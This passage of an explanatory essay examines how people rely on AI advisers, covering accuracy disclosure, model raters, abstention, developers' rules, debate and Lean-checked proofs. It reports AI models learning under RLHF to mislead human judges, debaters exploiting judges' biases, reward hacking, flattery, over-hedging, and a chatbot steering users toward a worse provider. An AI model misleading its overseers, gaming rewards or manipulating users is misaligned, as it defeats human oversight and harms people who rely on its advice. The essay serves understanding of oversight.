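| 20% | 22% | 14% | −5 points | 0 |
| 40% | 24% | 17% | −2 points | +2 points |
| 60% | 25% | 23% | +10 points | +10 points |

The percentages are switches as a share of all transcripts, including those where the two guesses already matched, so they are lower than the switch rates defined earlier.

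Disclosing the AI's accuracy helped when it was lower than people had assumed. In every group, participants who weren't told the accuracy expected the AI to be right about 60% of the time. Those who learned that it was right only 20% of the time switched to its answers less often and avoided the five-point loss that the others suffered. Some of the switches they avoided may have been to right answers, but most were not, because four of the AI's five guesses were wrong.

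Disclosing the AI's accuracy did not reduce under-reliance. People who knew that the AI was right 60% of the time got only 46% of their final answers right, when copying it would have got them 60%. On average they felt about 60% sure of their own guesses, so the AI seemed no better than they were, but only about 37% of those guesses were right. It is hard for people to use an adviser's accuracy without knowing their own. Even knowing both may not be enough, because Zonca and colleagues found that people who were told both figures gave the advice no more weight.

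The disclosed figure was also much more informative than any that a principal is likely to get, because it described exactly the five cases in front of the participant. The director would have only a benchmark score, and the benchmark may contain no product launches.

### Ratings from other models

One answer to this problem is to rate each recommendation separately. Qazi and colleagues tried this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Their earlier trial had shown that doctors made more mistakes when ChatGPT's advice was flawed. This time, they gave 72 doctors trained in using AI six written cases, with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 that the doctors could choose to open. The researchers had put serious errors in three of the recommendations.

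Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on medical benchmarks and, for each recommendation, a coloured light with a numerical rating. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The published result combines all six cases, so the gain could have come from rejecting more wrong advice, accepting more right advice, or both. The result also doesn't show whether the benchmark figure or the case-by-case rating produced the gain.

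According to the trial's registered plan, the rating was the average confidence of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. The light was red if this average was below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, orange if it was higher, and green only if all three models were 100% confident. GPT-5.1 is the model behind ChatGPT-5.1, so one of the three models was in effect rating its own output.

The rule is cautious because low confidence from a single model can be enough to alert the doctor. If ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy were 80%, and two models were completely confident but the third was only 30% confident, the average would be 77% and the light would be red. But if all three models make the same mistake, the light will be orange or green, and the doctor will have a new reason to believe the wrong answer.

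The director can work out how much shared error would make such ratings harmful. Suppose her system gets 20 out of 100 recommendations wrong. Without ratings, she checks all 100 quickly and catches six of the mistakes, so 14 remain. With ratings, she checks only the recommendations that the raters flag, but carefully enough to catch every mistake among them. If the raters flag 80% of the system's mistakes, four remain.

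If the raters share half of the system's mistakes and never flag those, but still flag 80% of the rest, she misses the ten shared mistakes and two others. Missing 12 is only slightly better than she would do without ratings. If the raters share three quarters of the mistakes, she misses 16 and would do better without the ratings. The ratings stop being useful once the raters share more than five eighths of the system's mistakes, because she no longer looks at anything they haven't flagged.

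One worry is that different models can make the same mistakes. Elliot Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, which tests a model that marks other models' answers to surgical patients, also warns that such marking may introduce correlated errors.

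The raters' job was probably easier in the trial with doctors than it would be in a hospital, because researchers had written the errors into the recommendations, and a model may easily spot a mistake it would not have made itself. A harder test would use mistakes that ChatGPT made unprompted, and report separately the cases in which all the raters approved of them.

### Declining to answer

An adviser that can tell when it is likely to be wrong could decline to answer. In an earlier example, the system was right in 63 of its 70 confident recommendations but only 7 of its 30 hedged ones. If it stayed silent in those 30 cases and the director decided them with her usual accuracy of 70%, she would get 21 of them right, for a total of 84, compared with 70 if she always followed the system. If those cases were also hard for her and she did no better than a coin toss, the total would fall to 78.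 If the system's confidence were unrelated to its accuracy, she would gain nothing, because she would get 49 cases right with its advice and 21 without it, for the same total of 70.

Wolczynski and colleagues tested how people react to an adviser that sometimes declines to give advice. Their 455 participants made eight decisions about personal finance, such as how to pay off debts. For each decision, they gave an answer, saw an AI system's recommendation and could then change their answer. For half of them, the system responded to two of the first six decisions with "No advice available". The researchers counted how often participants adopted its recommendation on the last two decisions, when everyone received one.

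| Participants | System always advised | System sometimes declined |
|---|---|---|
| Rated themselves as skilled with money | 38% | 53% |
| Everyone else | 73% | 68% |

Self-rated experts accepted more advice if the system had sometimes stayed silent. Everyone else accepted slightly less, but that difference could be due to chance. The silences seem to have prevented a decline in experts' acceptance over the session. Among experts whose first answer was poor, acceptance fell from 57% to 41% if the system always gave advice, and went from 61% to 67% if it sometimes gave none.

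Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to effort, since experts reported about 20% less mental strain when the system had declined some questions. But they estimate that the reduced strain accounts for only about 2 percentage points of the 15-point difference. They tested several other explanations, such as scarce advice seeming more valuable, but found no support for them, so most of the effect remains unexplained.

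The experiment was about under-reliance. The system never gave wrong advice, and it withheld advice at random, although participants had read that it would advise when its input was likely to be useful. It is therefore still unclear whether silence reduces mistaken deference. Silence could even increase it, if experts who had become more willing to accept advice also accepted wrong advice.

### Asking questions first

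An adviser that lacks information can ask for it instead of declining to advise. The director's system might ask whether she cares more about spring sales or about avoiding returns, and then give advice that fits her better. But people may conclude from such questions that the system has understood everything else.

Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is That Clear?* with 180 people and everyday tasks such as choosing a flat or planning a trip, each with a list of firm requirements. The assistant first asked half of the participants two questions about their preferences and then followed their answers. Everyone saw three of the assistant's plans, two of which broke a requirement. For instance, one plan for a new door lock would take two weeks, but the participant needed the lock within one.

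| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Sound plans accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Flawed plans accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Average time spent reading a plan | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |

The questions made people accept both kinds of plan more often, but didn't much change how well they could tell the two apart. Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable, because a plan based on someone's answers should suit them better than one that guesses their preferences, but a better fit doesn't justify overlooking a missed deadline.

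Among people who had answered the assistant's questions, 60% accepted a plan whose flaw concerned a topic it had asked about, compared with 43% when the flaw was elsewhere. If the assistant had asked whether they would install the lock themselves, for example, they were apparently less likely to check when it would arrive. They didn't report trusting the assistant more, so a survey about trust would not have detected the change.

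These participants had no plan of their own to give up, so the experiment measures acceptance of advice, and deference only indirectly. It gives no reason to stop assistants from asking questions, which can improve their answers. But an assistant that asks them needs some other safeguard against its mistakes.

### Evidence that is quick to check

The same experiment suggests that such a safeguard would have to help people notice the specific mistake. Afterwards, Zheng and colleagues explained each flaw and asked participants whether they had noticed it. Those who said they had noticed it accepted the flawed paragraph 24% of the time. Those who had only suspected that something was wrong accepted it 90% of the time, almost as often as those who had noticed nothing (92%). People's memories of what they noticed may be unreliable once they know the answer, but the gap is very large. This gap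 may explain why general warnings have uneven effects, since they create suspicion without pointing to a mistake.

An adviser can help people find a mistake by giving them something they can check quickly. In a pilot with 21 people, Zheng and colleagues planted two errors. Participants could find one by comparing the plan with the list of requirements on the same screen, but could find the other only by checking a source. Only six people found the first error, even though checking for it required no clicks, and one found the second.

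Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking the AI's answer against what they stand to gain. In their maze experiments, explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the answer much easier to verify. When people could solve the maze almost as easily alone, explanations made no difference.

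Spitzer and colleagues' study of radiologists provides the best evidence that checkable reasons can help people keep accepting correct advice. Radiologists who received explanations could compare each step with the scan. But those who saw only a diagnosis rejected wrong ones about as often, so the radiologists' training accounts for much of their success in rejecting wrong advice.

### What developers ask of their models

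Many of these remedies depend on how the adviser writes, which its developer can influence. Anthropic's constitution for Claude (published in January 2026) and OpenAI's Model Spec (2024, revised several times since) describe how each company wants its models to behave. Under both, a model should admit uncertainty and should not flatter or manipulate the people it advises.

The constitution asks Claude to express exactly as much confidence as it has, even if the evidence leads it to disagree with an official body. The 2025 versions of the Model Spec are more practical, asking a model to mention its uncertainty when it would affect what the user does, and to take more care when a mistake would be serious. The model should normally express uncertainty in everyday words, but give a number if asked. A director who uses ChatGPT should therefore ask for a number, since a phrase like "fairly likely"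 is hard to compare with an 83% threshold.

The constitution restricts how Claude may change someone's mind. It allows evidence, sound arguments, and appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant. One test is whether Claude would be comfortable telling the person how it is trying to influence them. The Model Spec instead forbids a model from steering users to pursue its own agenda, whether by psychological manipulation, by hiding relevant facts or by stressing some facts over others.

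The Model Spec and the constitution differ most in how they protect the user's own reasoning. The Model Spec mainly asks for objectivity, including a fair account of each side where people disagree. The constitution also asks Claude to encourage independent thinking over reliance on Claude, partly because a system that talks to so many people could make their opinions more alike. It accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, and Claude needn't teach them. The director might likewise be happy to rely on the system for customs codes but not for launch dates.

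These statements describe what the companies want, and independent tests suggest that models don't fully follow them. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) checked 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements in the developers' own published rules and found compliance gaps of up to 20%. The test used the developers' models as judges, so it may have missed failures that a model and its judge both overlook. It also predates the 2026 constitution.

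The experiments by Cheng and colleagues and by Maier and colleagues give more specific evidence about flattery. In these experiments, chatbots endorsed people's actions and plans more often than humans did, although neither team was evaluating models against either document. An adviser that seldom objects will be little help to the director when her plan is bad.

Rules about a model's own agenda also don't settle whether it is serving someone else's. The chatbot that steered Greubel and colleagues' participants towards the worse investment provider was built on an OpenAI model, but the researchers gave it that aim, standing in for a business selling a product. A principal who uses a company's chatbot therefore needs to know who instructed it as well as which developer made it.

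### The cost of too much caution

A model can avoid being confidently wrong by hedging every answer, but then its hedges don't help users tell which answers are more reliable. Suppose the model is right 95% of the time on half of the director's questions and 65% of the time on the other half, while she is right 70% of the time on both. If the model's wording shows which half a question belongs to, she can follow it on the first half and trust herself on the second, and she will be right about 82.5% of the time. If it hedges every answer equally, the best she can do is follow it every time and be right 80% of the time. If the hedging leads her to ignore the model, she will be right only 70% of the time.

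Both companies' documents warn against excessive caution, and the Model Spec has ranked the possible outcomes. A confident right answer is best, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and, worst of all, a confident wrong one. This order seems sensible, but it doesn't settle when a model should hedge. Suppose the five outcomes are worth 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2, and the model is right with probability p. Its expected score is then

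4p − 2 if it answers confidently, 2p − 1 if it hedges, and 0 if it declines.

With these values, the model should answer confidently when it is more than 50% likely to be right and decline when it is less than 50% likely, so hedging is never the best choice. Hedging becomes worthwhile only if a confident mistake is much worse than a hedged one. If a confident wrong answer scores −5 instead of −2, answering confidently has an expected score of 7p − 5, where p is the probability of being right, and the model should hedge when p is between 50% and 80%. If a confident wrong answer scores −20, the model should hedge when p is between 50% and 95%.

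How much a model should hedge depends on what the person would lose by acting on a mistake, and the model often lacks this information. When an answer is 80% likely to be right, a director choosing the colour of a leaflet wants it stated plainly. If she is about to commit the company to a launch date, she also needs to know that there is a 20% chance the answer is wrong.

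## Advisers whose work people cannot check

Suppose the director asks an AI system whether her company should move into medical devices over the next ten years. She can't test the move in one city first, she will wait years to see the result, and she may be less able than the system to judge its reasons. Someone who can't check a recommendation usually relies on the adviser's record or on how convincing its arguments are, but both are weaker evidence on a question like this.

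The record contains fewer results because outcomes come so late. She needed about 25 outcomes to tell a system that is right 80% of the time from one that is right 60% of the time. Even if she made 25 ten-year decisions this year, the developer would have replaced the system many times before the results came in. Companies that face similar decisions could pool their results, but that doesn't help with a decision nobody has faced before.

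Being convinced is also weaker evidence that the plan is good. When a colleague argues for a bad plan, she often finds a flaw in the argument. She will find fewer flaws in a much more able adviser's argument, whether or not the plan is good. If the system's arguments convince her almost as often when it is wrong as when it is right, being convinced adds little to the evidence from its record, and she has no record to go on for the ten-year question. Even when her own reasons are this weak, preemption applies only if she has grounds to treat the system as an authority on ten-year strategy.

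### The pressure to hand over

In *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (February 2026), published by the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt argues that people will find it increasingly hard to avoid deferring to AI systems. The paper is mainly about the companies that build AI. Greenblatt expects capable systems to work perhaps 50 times as fast as people, in thousands of copies or more. At that speed, one copy does about a year's work in a week. A company whose staff insist on understanding every decision will then fall behind one whose staff don't.

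He uses "deferring" to mean letting AI systems do virtually all the work of building their successors, managing the risks and choosing the strategy. This is closer to delegation than to taking advice. People could still correct the systems or shut them down, however, and would decide long-run questions of value themselves, such as how the world should be governed.

The argument from competition explains why people may hand over decisions, but it is not evidence that the decisions will be good. The argument is also weaker if rivals agree to slow down. Greenblatt would much prefer more time. If there is none, he thinks handing over to systems only just capable of the work is probably the best option left, even though rushing it "poses huge risks".

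He thinks the systems would have to be both aligned and wise. An aligned system pursues what people want, even on long and confusing work that nobody can check. A wise one judges well on questions where feedback is poor or never comes. A system might sincerely try to help the director but have bad judgement about the next ten years, or it might judge those years well but recommend whatever she will like. Developers have a commercial reason to fix mistakes that customers notice quickly, but much less reason to improve a model's judgement on questions that are only answered after the customer has paid.

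Rushing is dangerous mainly because these qualities take a long time to test. Greenblatt suggests giving systems comparable problems in fields that people understand better, asking them to reproduce unpublished research, and scoring their forecasts. Developers could also train a system under deliberately poor supervision, then use better supervision to see how much its behaviour has suffered. He expects this testing to be "a huge mess" if developers have only a few months. A project that would take people several years may also take them many months to check, because checking conceptual work is often not much easier than doing it.

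### Whether each system would improve the next

The first systems might not need to be perfect, only good enough to use their judgement to build wiser and better aligned successors, which would then do the same. Greenblatt calls this hope the "Basin of Good Deference".

The number of faults in the first AI system can determine whether its successors get better or worse. Suppose a system with fewer than ten serious faults finds and removes half of them when it builds its successor, while a system with ten or more has judgement too poor to find any. Each rebuild also adds two new faults. If the first system has eight faults, its successor has six, the next has five, and the number approaches four. If the first has 12, the next has 14 and the one after that has 16. People who can't recognise the faults can't tell which of these sequences they have started.

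Greenblatt is fairly confident that something like the basin exists, but much less sure how hard it is to reach. He guesses that the systems would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks, given a good start and a modest lead over less careful rivals, perhaps a month. That estimate doesn't include the chance of getting the good start, which is the subject of most of his article.

One objection is that people can't check the work of building a wiser successor either. If the first system has poor judgement, its assurance that the second has better judgement is weak evidence. Greenblatt acknowledges that this task is hard to supervise, and relies on testing how behaviour carries over from work people can check to work they can't.

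The human experts whose judgement he takes as a reasonable target disagree sharply about AI risk, so he suggests that the systems combine several ways of thinking. Another objection is that these experts seldom act on a mixture of their own views and their colleagues', much as participants in the advice experiments stuck to their own estimates. Systems that learned from the experts might do the same.

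The company developing an AI may also dislike good advice. Greenblatt points out that an honest system might criticize the company for being reckless, which would give the company a reason to train the honesty out. Or the company might keep the system honest but ignore its advice to slow down.

### A comparison with the people replaced

An earlier account, which calls the same step "passing the buck" to AI, proposes a weaker test, under which a developer should hand over if the AI systems are at least as capable and as trustworthy as the people they would replace. This test does not limit the absolute risk. If people had a 30% chance of causing a disaster and the AI systems had a 25% chance, the test would favour handing over, even though both risks are terrible and a long pause might be safer than either option.

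The two accounts agree that each system could help improve the next, but they differ on the main difficulty. In the earlier account, the main concern is a system that behaves well in tests and differently afterwards, while testing whether a system is able enough is expected to be fairly simple. Greenblatt assumes that deliberate deception has been dealt with and still sees many other problems. He has a point, because a system can fail at an unfamiliar task without deceiving anyone, just as a kind and honest musician might fail at running the economy.

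The earlier account also explains how a handover can happen before anyone decides on it. In its example, AI systems complete 10,000 research tasks a day, each worth four hours of human work. Spending five minutes reading each result would take more than 800 hours, a full day's work for about 100 people. A manager who clicks "approve" on all the results still has formal authority, in Aghion and Tirole's sense, but hardly any real authority.

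### Training on human approval

Developers train language models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate answers and the model is trained to produce answers they rate highly. This works less well when the raters can't tell right answers from wrong ones.

Suppose a model gets only 20% of some hard questions right, and people approve 90% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. Overall, they approve 66% of its answers. If the model learns to make its wrong answers more convincing, so that people approve 85% of those, its overall approval rises to 86% while its accuracy stays at 20%. To reach the same approval through accuracy alone, it would have to get 87% of the questions right. Becoming more convincing may be much easier.

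Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested for this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They gave people three to ten minutes to judge either computer programs a model had written or its answers to questions about long stories. After RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), people approved more of the model's work, but it was no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong work as right rose by 24.1% for the questions and 18.3% for the programs. A model rewarded for being correct misled people far less often when it was wrong.

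The result is less secure than it looked. Fluri, Chandna and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the original study's code and found that it had cut the stories very short. In about 87% of cases, the model could not have worked out the answer from the remaining text. The automatic judge that stood in for people during training was never given the story. A model trained this way can't learn to answer correctly, so it can only learn to persuade.

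Fluri and colleagues reran one version of the experiment with full stories and a newer model, and accuracy rose during training from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to guessing, but approval did not rise while accuracy fell, as it had originally. The missing text therefore explains much of the result but perhaps not all of it. They didn't repeat the human judging or the programming task. They also accept that training on approval gives a model an incentive to mislead, and note that this has happened in real products trained on users' reactions.

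Wen's team defended the missing information as realistic, since human judges often lack it too. That defense seems weak for a question about a story, because the developer could supply the story, but nobody can supply the missing information for the director's ten-year question. The experiment may therefore be a poor guide to ordinary training and a better one to advice that neither the adviser nor the judge can verify, though it can't show how large the effect would be for such advice.

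### Two advisers before a less informed judge

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 that two equally able AI systems argue for opposite answers while a person, or a weaker AI system, decides who is right. If one system's argument has a flaw that the judge would miss, its equally able opponent may point it out. In early experiments, debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see, but without such a text judges often did about as well by answering alone.

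*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate without a hidden text on 507 people. Participants chose between two statements about a little-known scientific or technological development, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half began with a mistaken belief about the topic. Some participants then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Others questioned a single copy, which argued for the statement the researchers had assigned it.

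| What people saw | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, then a weighted group vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvement after a debate is unlikely to be due to chance. But these participants started below the 50% that guessing would give, and in a group of about 90 people, their final score of 57.6% isn't clearly above 50%. Chance could also explain the nine-point gap between the final scores for debate and for the single adviser. The single adviser argued for the wrong statement half the time, so someone who always believed it would have scored 50%. An honest adviser of the same ability might have helped much more than the debate did.

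Carro and colleagues found that people who had read a debate were right 61% of the time, and 75% of the time when they rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, so their confidence was somewhat informative. Discussing the debate in groups afterwards made no clear difference, and counting separate votes gave the best results.

AI judges gained less reliably from reading debates. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Gemma-3-4B, a small model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. This is a problem for any plan that relies on weaker systems to check the work of stronger ones.

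In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), debate improved a weak judge's decisions on coding and logic problems only if the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and if the judge checked the critic's claims instead of taking them on trust. Where debate failed, judges did far less checking once a critic had spoken. A single independent critique gave most of the benefit. The director could therefore have a second system criticise the medical-devices plan once and spend her time checking its objections, provided they are of a kind she can check.

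A debater can also win by exploiting the judge's weaknesses. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) had people judge debates in which one side's arguments played on a cognitive bias, such as the tendency to find long answers persuasive. Most judges sided with the debater who did this. Judges who mentioned the bias in their comments sided with that debater about as often (62%) as those who didn't (64%). Only two of the eight judges who based their verdict on inconsistencies in the debate sided with that debater, which is hopeful, but eight is a very small sample.

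Debate may be more useful in training, where a judge's verdicts shape what a model learns. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one AI player proposes a solution, another criticises it, the first replies, and an AI judge decides. This training made the models less prone to reward hacking, earning a high score without doing the task properly. It doesn't remove the problem. Carro and colleagues cite another experiment from this year in which debate training improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

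### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, people can sometimes check work they could never have done themselves. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by a model it had not released. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*, the manuscripts cover 372 families of results, including solutions to hundreds of open questions, and many of the proofs are also written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check them.

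To put a proof into Lean, someone has to write out every definition and step in a form the computer can test. The computer then checks whether the conclusion follows from the premises and the rules, as Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) explains. A reader who accepts the result has to trust the checking program and make sure that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims. She doesn't have to trust the model, so it doesn't matter how confidently the manuscript is worded or how often the model has been wrong.

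Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that only about 42% of the main results had a version in Lean, which lets a computer check the proof. The day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof, and it revised 14 others. Readers depend on specialists to check the results without a Lean version. The model spent about three hours of heavy computing on each manuscript, but specialists will need a long time to get through hundreds of them. The collection also doesn't show how far to trust the model's next answer, because OpenAI gave it about 4,000 problems and published only a selection of the results.

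A Lean check also can't show that a theorem is new or important. The independent group of mathematicians OpenAI consulted says that machine-made arguments don't remove the need for human understanding and collective checking.

### Why strategic advice has no such check

A computer could confirm that the move into medical devices will pay off if the market grows by 8% a year and the company wins a tenth of it, but not that either will happen. Mathematicians settle their premises before they start, while most of the director's uncertainty is about her premises. If her plan rests on ten independent assumptions, each 95% likely to hold, there is only about a 60% chance that all ten will hold, even if the reasoning that connects them is sound.

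The recommendation also contains value judgements that no calculation can verify, such as whether steady jobs matter more than growth. As with the launch date, she will never see how the other choice would have turned out.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) proposes a test weaker than a proof, in which a person accepts an AI system's answer only if it passes a series of checks, each with a known limit on how often it lets a false claim through. If a false claim has at most an even chance of passing each check, whatever happened in the earlier ones, its chance of passing ten checks is less than one in a thousand. The limit has to hold even if the system's answers influence what the person asks next.

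The director could use checks like these on particular claims, such as a competitor's sales or how long a regulator takes to approve a device. Nobody knows of a check with such a limit for the claim that medical devices are the best use of her company's next ten years. More effort may not help much either. Greenblatt notes that in some fields, including philosophy and other conceptual work, people can't reach a highly accurate answer just by spending much more time.

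She can at least ask for forecasts she can check soon. If the system recommends medical devices because hospitals are about to change how they buy equipment, she can ask what share of hospitals will have changed within a year. If the forecast is badly wrong, she can reconsider while most of the money is unspent. If it is right, she has learned something about the system's one-year forecasts, but less about its ten-year forecasts.
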